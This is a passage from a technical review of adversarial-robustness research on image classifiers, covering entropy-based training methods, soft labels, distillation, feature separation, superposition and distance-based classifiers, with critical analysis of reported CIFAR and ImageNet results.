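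## Other ways of using entropy, and the case for lowering it

Entropy maximisation and label smoothing both act on a network's output for a training image. Other methods with entropy in their name or derivation apply it to other things, such as the randomness of the attack or the uncertainty of the output on a distorted image, so they don't all test whether softer outputs help. One recent method improves on ordinary adversarial training by making part of the output less even.

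### Randomness in the attack

Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, replace the single worst perturbed image with an average over many. Their method, ATENT, draws a perturbed image x′ from the distribution

p(x′ | x) ∝ exp( L(x′, y) − (γ/2) · ‖x′ − x‖² )

and trains the network to reduce the average loss over these draws. Images with a high loss are more likely, and images far from the original are less likely, with γ setting how much distance counts.

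The formula works like a softmax over images. Suppose there were only three possible perturbed images, equally far from the original, with losses of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the average loss would be 1.58. Adversarial training would use only the first image, with its loss of 2.

ATENT uses the entropy of p, the distribution over perturbed images. By a standard result from statistical physics, p maximises the average of the exponent plus its own entropy. Without the entropy term, p would put all its probability on the single worst image. The entropy term therefore makes the attack more varied, and nothing in ATENT's loss directly rewards less confident outputs.

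Computing the average exactly is impractical for an image with 3,072 values, so Jagatap and colleagues sample from p with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added noise:

x′ ← x′ + η · ( ∇L(x′, y) + γ(x − x′) ) + √(2η) · s · noise

The gradient raises the loss, the next term pulls the image back towards the original, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one point. With s = 1 and enough small steps, the samples follow p. For ℓ∞ attacks, the method clips the perturbation instead of pulling the image back.

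In their main experiments, however, s is 0.001. Reducing the noise this much is equivalent to raising p to the power 1/s², or one million, which puts almost all the probability on the worst images. The training loss also gives 90 percent of its weight to the last sample of each search. In practice, ATENT is therefore close to adversarial training with a slightly noisy attack, and Jagatap and colleagues describe it as similar to noisy PGD training.

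The results are similar too. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained with ATENT had 85.7 percent clean accuracy and 57.2 percent under 20-step PGD, compared with 84.9 and 56.6 percent for TRADES. Adversarial training reached 56.8 percent under PGD when stopped at its best point. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of a TRADES model with the same clean accuracy by more than three points, so differences of less than one point under PGD are weak evidence.

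ATENT adapts an earlier method, Entropy-SGD, but averages over nearby images instead of nearby weights. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, accuracy under PGD was 1.0 percent for ordinary training, 1.2 percent for Entropy-SGD and 96.4 percent for ATENT.

### Searching for images that leave the network unsure

In *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020) make predictive entropy part of the attack. For each training image, they look for a new image x′ that maximises

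L(x′, y) + β · H(p(x′)) − γ · ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖²

where p(x′) is the network's output and z its internal features. They add x′ to the training set with the original label and train with cross-entropy as usual. The attack looks for images on which the network is unsure, and training then makes the network more confident on them. This is the reverse of entropy maximisation.

The entropy term comes from the information bottleneck, the principle that a network's internal features Z should keep only the information about the input X that helps to predict the label. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. Training should reduce it, so an attacker who wants difficult images should increase it. It is too hard to compute for images, but the predicted label Ŷ depends on X only through Z and can't contain more information about X than Z does:

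I(X; Z) ≥ I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X) = H(Ŷ)

The last step holds because a fixed network always gives the same image the same label, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero. Zhao and colleagues then estimate H(Ŷ) by the average entropy of the network's outputs.

This estimate is hard to justify. H(Ŷ) measures how varied the predicted labels are across the dataset. A network that predicts ten classes equally often, always with complete confidence, has the highest possible H(Ŷ), 2.30, but an average output entropy of zero. If each label were instead drawn at random from the output probabilities, the average output entropy would be H(Ŷ|X), which the formula subtracts, so increasing it could reduce the information.

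The experiments are a better argument for the entropy term because they also test the method without it. Training on 10,000 MNIST digits gave 35.7 percent accuracy on SVHN house numbers without the term and 42.0 percent with it. On CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, the term raised average accuracy across four network designs from 75.1 to 80.5 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for adversarial training. These tests measure robustness to unfamiliar and corrupted images, not to adversarial attacks.

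### Uncertainty far from the training images

RCAD, short for "reducing confidence along adversarial directions", does reward uncertain outputs, but only on images that no longer resemble the training data. Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, take one large step in the direction that increases the loss,

x̃ = x + α · ∇ₓL(x, y)

and train the network to minimise

−ln p_y(x) − λ · H(p(x̃))

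The step size α is about 0.5, roughly ten times the typical size for adversarial examples. The network still learns to be confident on the original image x. Adversarial training, by contrast, uses a much smaller step and trains the network to predict the original label at the new point.

Setlur and colleagues want to improve clean accuracy. In their explanation, some noise in a small training set happens to match the labels. If a network relies on this noise, the adversarial direction contains much of it, and a large step in that direction exaggerates it. Rewarding uncertainty on the resulting image teaches the network to ignore the noise.

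They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with one real feature and many noise features. In a small demonstration with 20 training examples, ordinary training reached no more than 70 percent test accuracy in its first 100 steps. A further 100 steps of RCAD with α = 0.7 raised this to 100 percent. With α = 0.01, the classifier relied on noise even more, because the slightly perturbed examples still contained the real feature and the classifier unlearned that as well. Rewarding entropy on the training images themselves may have the same drawback, though a linear classifier with weights of limited length is a poor model of a deep network.

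On real images, RCAD raised clean accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons across six datasets and four standard training methods. The gains were typically 1 to 3 points and tended to be larger with fewer training images. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-100, RCAD helped only when α was above 0.5. Label smoothing on the same distant images worked about as well, so the choice of images seems to matter more than the form of the penalty.

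These gains don't show that a network can become robust without losing accuracy, since RCAD doesn't train the network to keep its answer under small perturbations. They also appear to conflict with the fixed-rule experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which perturbations contained cues that remained useful on new images. If adversarial directions contained only such cues, suppressing them should lower clean accuracy. The improvement suggests that large steps also exaggerate many accidental cues, especially when training images are scarce.

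### Soft labels that differ by image

Uniform label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, however much or little it resembles the image. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, take the probabilities from a second copy of the network instead. The copy's weights are a running average of the weights during training:

θ_avg ← 0.995 · θ_avg + 0.005 · θ

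For each clean image, the averaged network produces logits z, which a temperature τ softens into probabilities P = softmax(z/τ). The training target mixes these with the ordinary label:

target = λ_x · P + (1 − λ_x) · label

λ_x = λ − (max P − P_y), limited to between 0 and 1

The correction to λ reduces the averaged network's influence when that network predicts the wrong class, and guarantees that the true class keeps the highest probability as long as λ is below 1.

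Suppose the averaged network gives logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird, with τ = 2 and λ = 0.7. If the image shows a cat, the target probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. Uniform smoothing with the same probability for cat would give dog and bird 0.17 each. If the image shows a dog, λ_x falls to 0.50, and the target probabilities become 0.25 for cat, 0.65 for dog and 0.09 for bird.

On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 during training and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, as the averaged network becomes more reliable. The new targets replace the ordinary labels both in the attack and in the weight update. In one comparison, Wu, Wang and Chen kept the schedule for λ but used a uniform distribution for P:

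| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| With uniform smoothing | 82.4% | 49.8% |
| With self-distilled labels | 82.4% | 50.4% |

Uniform smoothing accounts for about 1.0 of the 1.6 points gained in robust accuracy. Information about which classes resemble each other adds at most 0.6 points, and clean accuracy doesn't improve.

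These figures come from the best point in training. By the end, accuracy under AutoAttack had fallen to 43.2 percent with ordinary adversarial training, compared with 47.2 percent with self-distilled labels. Clean accuracy was 83.8 and 85.1 percent respectively. Soft labels therefore reduce overfitting, but stopping early already prevents much of the loss in accuracy. They also help less when added to stronger methods. On a larger network that already used averaged weights and small adversarial changes to the weights, self-distilled labels raised robust accuracy from 55.0 to 55.3 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 87.4 to 86.1 percent.

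### Learning from a clean and a robust teacher

Wu, Wang and Chen advise against copying an ordinary network's outputs on clean images, because robust networks are naturally less confident there. A method from July 2026 does exactly this. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, train a small "student" network to imitate two larger "teachers", one trained on clean images and one trained to be robust. The student minimises

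(1 − α) · CE(clean teacher on x, student on x) + α · CE(robust teacher on x′, student on x′) + β · D

where CE is cross-entropy, α is 0.9, and D measures how much the student's internal features differ from those of the teachers. In the version called double distillation, D includes only the robust teacher's features. In joint distillation, it includes those of both.

The method extends information bottleneck distillation, which has only a robust teacher. In principle, the bottleneck limits how much information the features carry about the image. In practice, the loss contains no measure of that information, nor a reward for entropy, and matching the teacher's features serves as a substitute. The method is therefore better evidence about learning from teachers than about entropy. Takahashi and colleagues report these results, with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

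| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.5% | 49.8% | 57.4% | 24.9% |
| Robust teacher only | 83.6% | 51.8% | 58.3% | 29.0% |
| Double distillation | 84.1% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 28.3% |
| Joint distillation | 84.0% | 51.9% | 59.5% | 28.8% |
| B-MTARD | 89.5% | 45.1% | 65.3% | 23.1% |

Most of the improvement in robustness over TRADES comes from the robust teacher. Adding a clean teacher raises clean accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and about one point on CIFAR-100. It changes robustness little and makes training take about 1.5 times as long.

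B-MTARD, an earlier method with two teachers, adjusts the balance between them during training. On both datasets, it has much higher clean accuracy than TRADES but is less robust. When Takahashi and colleagues added this balancing to joint distillation, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 86.8 percent and robust accuracy fell to 47.1 percent. Giving the clean teacher more influence thus mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy, which partly supports the warning from Wu, Wang and Chen.

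### The case for sparse outputs

Some researchers train networks to give more confident outputs. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) alters an image slightly to make its true class more likely, then trains the network to give the attacked image the same output as this easier version. But high confidence may come from the wrong cues. *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* reports that high-confidence outputs depend partly on the background of a picture, and that networks trained to match them overfit to the background.

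Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Nasty Adversarial Training*, argue for sparse outputs, in which a few classes have nearly all the probability. The idea comes from "nasty training", a way of protecting a network from being copied. A competitor can copy a network by training another one on its outputs, and sparse outputs make this harder.

According to a published summary of *Nasty Adversarial Training*, the method adds one term to adversarial training:

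−ln p_y − ω · KL(p‖a)

Here a is the output of a second, ordinarily trained network with fixed weights, and a temperature softens both outputs in the divergence. The minus sign rewards the new network for differing from the ordinary one. An ordinary network tends to give one class a high probability and spread the remaining probability evenly, so the new network can differ by concentrating the remainder on a few classes. These tend to be classes similar to the true one, such as dog for a picture of a cat.

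Zhou and colleagues explain the sparsity by expanding the divergence in powers of a_k − p_k. The first important term is

½ · Σ_k (a_k − p_k)² / p_k

Dividing by p_k gives the most weight to the least likely classes, so the loss pushes their probabilities further towards zero. But the expansion is valid only while a_k is at most twice p_k, a condition that fails when p_k is close to zero.

A more reliable explanation uses complement entropy H(c), the entropy of the wrong classes alone. If the ordinary network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

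KL(p‖a) = KL(p_y‖a_y) + (1 − p_y) · ( ln(K − 1) − H(c) )

where KL(p_y‖a_y) compares only the true class with all the others together. The second part rewards low complement entropy, which is sparsity. The first part rewards a different confidence in the true class. If the ordinary network is already almost certain, the new network can differ much more by being less confident than by being more confident.

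For example, let the ordinary network's output be (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with the first class as the true one:

| New network's output | Predictive entropy | Complement entropy | KL(p‖a) | Margin over nearest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.4 |

The divergence favours the third output, although that output has the highest predictive entropy. Cross-entropy works against such a large loss of confidence, and the method gives the divergence only a small weight. In tests of weights from 0 to 0.12, robustness was highest at 0.06.

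The argument that sparsity improves robustness rests on distance to the decision boundary. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) keeps the network from raising logits just by enlarging its weights, so if the true class has a much higher logit than the others, the image should lie far from the boundary. An attacker would then need a larger perturbation. According to the summary, measured distances to the boundary support this.

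The table shows a weakness in the argument, because for a given confidence in the true class, concentrating the remaining probability on a single rival narrows the margin. An output of (0.90, 0.10, 0.00), for example, has a margin of 2.2. Sparsity widens the smallest margin only if the true class gains enough of the probability that the unlikely classes lose. The argument also concerns distances in the network's last features, and a large distance there offers little protection if a small change to the pixels moves those features a long way.

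The gains measured for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 are nevertheless substantial. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Average over several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.2% | 51.7% | 59.5% |
| AWP | 85.6% | 53.9% | 61.7% |
| Nasty Adversarial Training | 89.2% | 53.0% | 65.9% |

Nasty Adversarial Training has 4.0 points higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training and 1.3 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Its average over attacks looks more impressive, but AutoAttack is the stricter test, and AWP does better on it. The figures for Nasty Adversarial Training are also from its best point in training. By the end, its clean accuracy had fallen to 87.3 percent and its accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.2 percent.

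### Where the two arguments conflict

Predictive entropy has one part that depends on the true class and one that depends on the wrong classes:

H(p) = h(p_y) + (1 − p_y) · H(c)

where h(p_y) is the entropy of the two-way choice between the true class and all the others. Entropy maximisation and label smoothing lower confidence in the true class and also even out the wrong classes. Nasty Adversarial Training makes the wrong classes less even, but its extra term can also lower confidence in the true class. It therefore contradicts the high-entropy methods on how to divide probability among the wrong classes, but not necessarily on how confident the network should be.

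The two-class theorems of Wu, Gao and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because with a single wrong class the complement entropy is always zero.

Self-distilled labels are less certain than ordinary labels, as uniformly smoothed labels are, but they give more of the remaining probability to similar classes, as Nasty Adversarial Training does. Wu, Wang and Chen found that training with them gave 0.6 points more robustness than uniform smoothing. Guided complement entropy, which rewards an even split among the wrong classes, improved robustness by only 0.1 points when Chen and colleagues added it to adversarial training. These results slightly favour an uneven split, but the differences are small and come from different networks and attacks.

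## What robust training does to learned features

An adversarially trained network might mislabel more clean images because its features no longer separate the classes, or because its last layer makes poor use of features that still separate them. Clean accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have examined the features directly. They have compared the spread of each class with the distance between classes, estimated how much information the features contain about the input, and counted the features in a layer. These measurements are evidence about whether robust training removes class information that a robust classifier could use, or only cues that an attacker could reverse.

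### Spread within and between classes

In the layer before the output, each image has a vector of features z. If these vectors lie close to the mean for their class, and the class means lie far apart, even a simple classifier can separate the classes. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, measure this with angles:

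spread ratio = Σ (1 − cos(z, μ_y)) / Σ (1 − cos(μ_y, μ))

Both sums run over all images, μ_y is the mean feature vector for the image's class, and μ is the mean of all the feature vectors. A lower ratio means better separation. If every feature vector lies 30 degrees from its class mean and every class mean lies 60 degrees from the overall mean, the ratio is about 0.13/0.50, or 0.27.

The paper that proposes Adv-DPNP compares several ways of training the same network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The methods include Adv-DPNP itself and MART, a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified images.

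| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Spread ratio, clean | Spread ratio, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.20 | 2.85 |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 48.2% | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 49.0% | 0.97 | 1.56 |
| MART | 79.6% | 48.2% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 49.2% | 0.29 | 0.44 |

On clean images, all the robust methods separate the classes less well than ordinary training does, but under attack they separate them much better. The ratio used to measure this separation is a poor guide to accuracy. MART's ratio is less than half that of TRADES, which indicates better separation, but MART has lower clean accuracy.

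*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) described how features of the training images change when ordinary training continues long after a network labels all of those images correctly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means move as far apart as they can, with equal angles between them. The paper tracks the shrinking with Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B† is the pseudoinverse of the covariance between class means, and C is the number of classes.

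*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same arrangement after 400 epochs of adversarial training. Clean and attacked training images form the same pattern of class means, with somewhat more spread around them than in ordinary networks. Adversarial training can therefore separate the classes almost completely on training images, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that robustness mostly fails to carry over to new images. The collapse is much weaker under TRADES, even though the network fits the training images just as well.

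### Keeping classes compact and apart

Adv-DPNP tries to improve the separation directly. It gives each class a prototype c, a vector that serves both as the classifier's weights for that class and as the centre of the class. The loss for an image includes

−ln p_y + (λ/2) · ‖z − c_y‖²

where the second term pulls the features towards the right prototype. Another term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, and a KL penalty like that of TRADES keeps clean and attacked outputs similar. Attacked images update the rest of the network but not the prototypes, so the class centres depend mainly on clean data.

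Crowded class centres explain little of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Adv-DPNP moves the centres almost as far apart as possible. Ten vectors separated by equal angles can be at most 96.4 degrees apart, and the average angle between a prototype and its nearest neighbour is 95.3 degrees, compared with 73.9 degrees for the classifier weights under adversarial training. Yet clean accuracy rises by only 0.9 points and remains almost ten points below that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, the spread ratio falls from 1.34 to 0.57, but clean accuracy rises only from 57.9 to 59.8 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for ordinary training.

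The small gains in robustness look real. Running PGD for 500 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one point, and AutoAttack gives a similar ranking. One of the scores that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report is less fair to the other methods because it treats classifier weights as class centres, and standard adversarial training has no term that makes them class centres.

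### Information about the input

Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, ask how much the features reveal about the image. They start from the Fisher information F, a matrix that describes how strongly the features respond to small changes in the input. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, the largest possible change in the features, measured as a KL divergence, is about

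(ε²/2) · λ₁

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F, the sensitivity in the steepest direction. Adversarial training penalises this quantity. Random noise of the same length would penalise only the average eigenvalue. If a network responded to just one of the 3,072 directions in a CIFAR-10 image, the penalty from noise would be 3,072 times smaller.

They then use a formula for "effective information", the information about the input that survives small random changes to the network's weights. It increases with the determinant of F, the product of all its eigenvalues. They conclude that adversarial training reduces effective information, but this doesn't follow from a lower λ₁ alone. If two eigenvalues change from 9 and 1 to 4 and 4, the largest falls but the product rises from 9 to 16. Their measurements give the claim some independent support. ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with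 a larger ε tolerated more noise in their weights, a sign that the weights store less information about the training set.

The result seems to conflict with evidence that robust features retain much of the image. Adjusting random noise until its robust features match those of a photograph produces a recognisable copy, even for photographs unlike the training images. Terzi and colleagues answer that the classifier can't use all of this information. Training constantly makes small random changes to the weights, and the classifier can rely only on information that survives them. Their phrase "reduces information" refers only to this usable part.

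### Testing the features on other tasks

A more direct test is to freeze the features and train a new linear classifier on them. Terzi and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training at an ℓ2 distance of 3, and measured clean accuracy on eleven other datasets. These are eight of them:

| New task | Ordinary features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|
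| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.5% | 76.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 93.8% |
| Flowers | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| Cars | 50.1% | 40.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 72.8% | 63.1% |
| Birds | 53.6% | 35.9% |
| Dogs | 88.4% | 66.3% |

Terzi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely each dataset resembles ImageNet. Robust features help more on less similar datasets, while ordinary features are better on similar ones. The dog photographs come from ImageNet itself, and robust features do 22 points worse on them.

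Image size may also explain the difference. The robust network does better on all five datasets of tiny images, 28 or 32 pixels across, and worse on all six datasets of full-size photographs. Tiny images contain no fine detail, so a network that relies on it has little to use. But size can't be the whole explanation, because when the original network was trained on CIFAR-100, ordinary features did better on CIFAR-10, with 80.2 percent compared with 74.5 percent, although both datasets have images of the same size. Robust features still did better on SVHN, with 70.6 percent compared with 55.6 percent.

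Whichever explanation is right, the results for dogs and birds are good evidence that robust features separate similar classes less well. They are much better evidence than the plots Terzi and colleagues describe using the phrase "less discriminative". Those plots show the features of 512 CIFAR-10 images reduced to two dimensions by t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances.

### More features than dimensions

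Robust networks might also separate classes less well because they represent fewer features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced a way to study this in small networks that compress an input x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx, and x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. If only a few features are active at a time, the network can learn to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions must then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. A represented feature has a column of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions gives the number of features per dimension.

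The overlaps help an attacker because a perturbation can act through every overlapping feature at once. If 100 equally strong features share 20 dimensions evenly, a perturbation of a given ℓ2 length can move a reconstructed feature's pre-ReLU value √5 (about 2.2) times as far as it could without overlaps. In the 2022 experiments, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. If superposition makes networks fragile, robust networks have to represent fewer features, which would explain their lower accuracy.

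Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed that adversarial training lowers the number of features per dimension in these small networks, but they had only indirect evidence for real ones. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features, on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once.

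Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested which features adversarial training removes. He used the same small network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but made 30 features strong (amplitude 6.0) and 70 weak (amplitude 0.2). The weak features stand in for non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

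The clean result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length of the input, or five or more times the size of an active weak feature. An attacker can therefore overwrite any weak feature, while the network loses very little by ignoring it, since the squared error from a weak feature is 900 times smaller than from a strong one. The task also has no labels, so the weak features can't be useful for classification, as non-robust features are in photographs. Elimadi acknowledges that the setting is far simpler than real classification. He also limited the main experiments to sparsity levels at which adversarial training consistently drops more features than ordinary training.

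In larger networks the number of features doesn't always fall. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, count features by applying Shannon entropy to the output of a sparse autoencoder. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

F = exp( −Σ_i p_i ln p_i )

Four equally active features count as 4, but four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 count as only 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition.

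Adversarial training raised the number of features in some networks and lowered it in others. The number rose by up to 100 percent on simple two-class tasks and fell by up to 60 percent on ten-class tasks. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the deep layers had up to four times as many as before. The deep layers did not gain features when the network was a quarter of its usual width.

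Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds features for defence when it has spare capacity and drops features when it doesn't. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used the same design on ImageNet, a much harder task. But the two studies use different measures, and the feature counts depend on how well the autoencoder works. The counts also don't show whether the additional features help to separate classes. Still, the growth in the number of features in the deep layers shows that robustness doesn't require less superposition in every layer.

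### Features that several classes share

The number of features also says nothing about which classes they serve. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both "automobile" and "truck". Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measure how much a network uses such features. For each class i they list how much each feature contributes to the logit:

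A_i = (z_1 W_i1, …, z_n W_in)

where W_ij is the weight of feature j for class i. They average this list over attacked test images of the class, and compute the cosine similarity between the lists for every pair of classes. The sum of the positive similarities, counting each pair in both directions, can range from 0 to 90 for ten classes.

They tracked this score over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108 and then fell, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising, a pattern known as robust overfitting.

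| ε in training | Similarity, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

At ε = 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the similarity hardly changed between the best epoch and the last. In adversarial training with a one-step attack, the score fell to 2.1 when robust accuracy suddenly dropped to almost zero.

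Wei and colleagues propose the following explanation. Early in training, wheels help the network rule out birds and frogs, which reduces the loss. Later, most of the remaining loss comes from the probability that wheels give to "truck" in a picture of a car. Training with ordinary labels penalises that probability, so the network relies instead on features that only cars have, such as roof shape. This leaves it with less evidence for classifying new images.

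They illustrate this with an invented task. Each of three classes has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move every feature by up to ε. The classifier gives weight w₁ to the features that belong to one class and w₂ to the shared ones. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the average loss works out as

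−w₁ · (μ − 2ε) − w₂ · (μ − σ/√π − 2ε)

The term σ/√π appears because the loss compares the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class, which is the one the shared features rule out least well. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training sets w₂ to zero once ε exceeds 0.36 but keeps w₁ positive up to ε = 0.5. Label smoothing raises the 0.36 limit because it favours higher logits for the other classes, which the shared features produce.

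They also prove that raising w₂ up to w₁ makes the true class more likely to beat any given rival under attack. But the classifier is right only when the true class beats both rivals. In this example, under attack at ε = 0.4, equal weights let the true class beat any given rival 71.4 percent of the time, but both rivals only 57.4 percent of the time. A classifier that ignores shared features is right 65.5 percent of the time under the same attack. The invented task therefore doesn't prove that training gives up shared features too soon.

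The measurements are stronger evidence, although they are correlations. Similarity and robust accuracy fall together across several datasets and network designs, and both stay nearly constant when the network learns from a teacher's soft outputs instead of ordinary labels. If the teacher gives "truck" some probability for a picture of a car, the network is no longer pushed to ignore wheels. This would explain why the self-distilled labels of Wu, Wang and Chen reduced robust overfitting and did slightly better than uniform smoothing, which gives "frog" as much probability as "truck".

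Losing shared features late in training need not reduce accuracy on clean images. In Wu, Wang and Chen's experiments, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Ordinary networks have the highest clean accuracy but lower similarity scores than adversarially trained ones, though Wei and colleagues computed those scores on clean images.

### Inner products and distances

The last layer can also affect how well a network separates classes and resists attacks. A standard classifier scores class i by the inner product ⟨z, w_i⟩ of the features with a reference vector for that class. A distance-based classifier uses −‖z − w_i‖ instead, so the nearest reference vector wins. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, compares how much each score changes, relative to its size, when an attack moves the features by e:

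inner product: ‖e‖ · |cos γ| / (‖z‖ · |cos θ|)

distance: at most ‖e‖ / ‖z − w_i‖

where θ is the angle between z and w_i, and γ the angle between e and w_i. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the features lie on average 67 degrees from the reference vector of their own class and 90 degrees from the others. Let z and w_i have length 1 and lie 67 degrees apart, and let e have length 0.1 and point along w_i. The inner product changes by 26 percent, while the distance can change by no more than 9 percent. Near 90 degrees the inner product is close to zero, so its relative change can be enormous.

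Wang argues that this sensitivity lets an inner-product classifier pick up small differences between similar classes, but also lets a small perturbation change the scores.

The argument has a gap, because a prediction depends on which score is highest and not on how much each one changes. The squared distance is

‖z − w_i‖² = ‖z‖² − 2⟨z, w_i⟩ + ‖w_i‖²

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest reference vector is therefore the same as choosing the largest value of ⟨z, w_i⟩ − ‖w_i‖²/2, which is an inner product plus a constant for each class. For the same features, a distance-based classifier is just one kind of inner-product classifier. If it is more robust, the reason must be that training gives it different features or reference vectors, or that the attack works less well against it. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves their effect on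 the predicted class open.

His method combines the two. It freezes the features of a trained robust network, then computes reference vectors from long-run class averages and from the current batch of images, grouped by the original classifier's predictions. Each image is assigned the class of the nearest vector. On four robust CIFAR-10 networks, this raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points. For the most robust of them, robust accuracy rose from 74.1 to 76.4 percent and clean accuracy fell from 93.7 to 91.9 percent. On three CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

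| Classifier on a robust ImageNet network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original inner product | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Plain distance | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Combined method | 78.0% | 60.6% |

The plain distance-based classifier is worse on both counts, which is hard to square with the idea that distances are inherently more robust.

Wang warns that standard attacks would overstate the robustness of the combined method. Grouping images by predicted class makes the reference vectors change abruptly when a prediction changes, which makes the gradients unreliable for the attack. He therefore attacks the original classifier and a smoothed version of the new one, then tests the resulting images on the new classifier itself. He also uses the gradient-free Square Attack. To save computation, he uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, cuts the attack from 100 steps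 to 40, and leaves out FAB. He estimates that these changes raise the robust accuracy of all the networks by about half a point.

These precautions are sensible, but the comparison is still uneven. Gradient attacks can target the original classifier directly but reach the new one only through stand-ins, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. The smallest gain, 0.4 points, is only ten of 2,500 images.

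### Measured and inferred losses

The dog photographs provide the clearest measurement of lost discriminative power. A new classifier learned from clean images in both cases, so the 22-point gap must come from the features rather than a poorly trained last layer. However, the measurement applies only to linear classifiers. A more complex classifier might recover some of what distinguishes the breeds, because robust features still allow a rough reconstruction of the image. The missing information is probably fine detail that an attacker can reverse, but the transfer results don't test that.

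The evidence is less direct for CIFAR-10. The wider spread of each class is a measured loss, but it doesn't track accuracy closely enough to explain the ten-point drop in accuracy. Attributing that drop to lost features is still an inference from accuracy. A direct test would train a new classifier on the frozen features of a robust CIFAR-10 network, using clean images of the same ten classes. The claim that robust networks are less accurate because they represent fewer features is also an inference, since the direct evidence comes from small networks that reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them.

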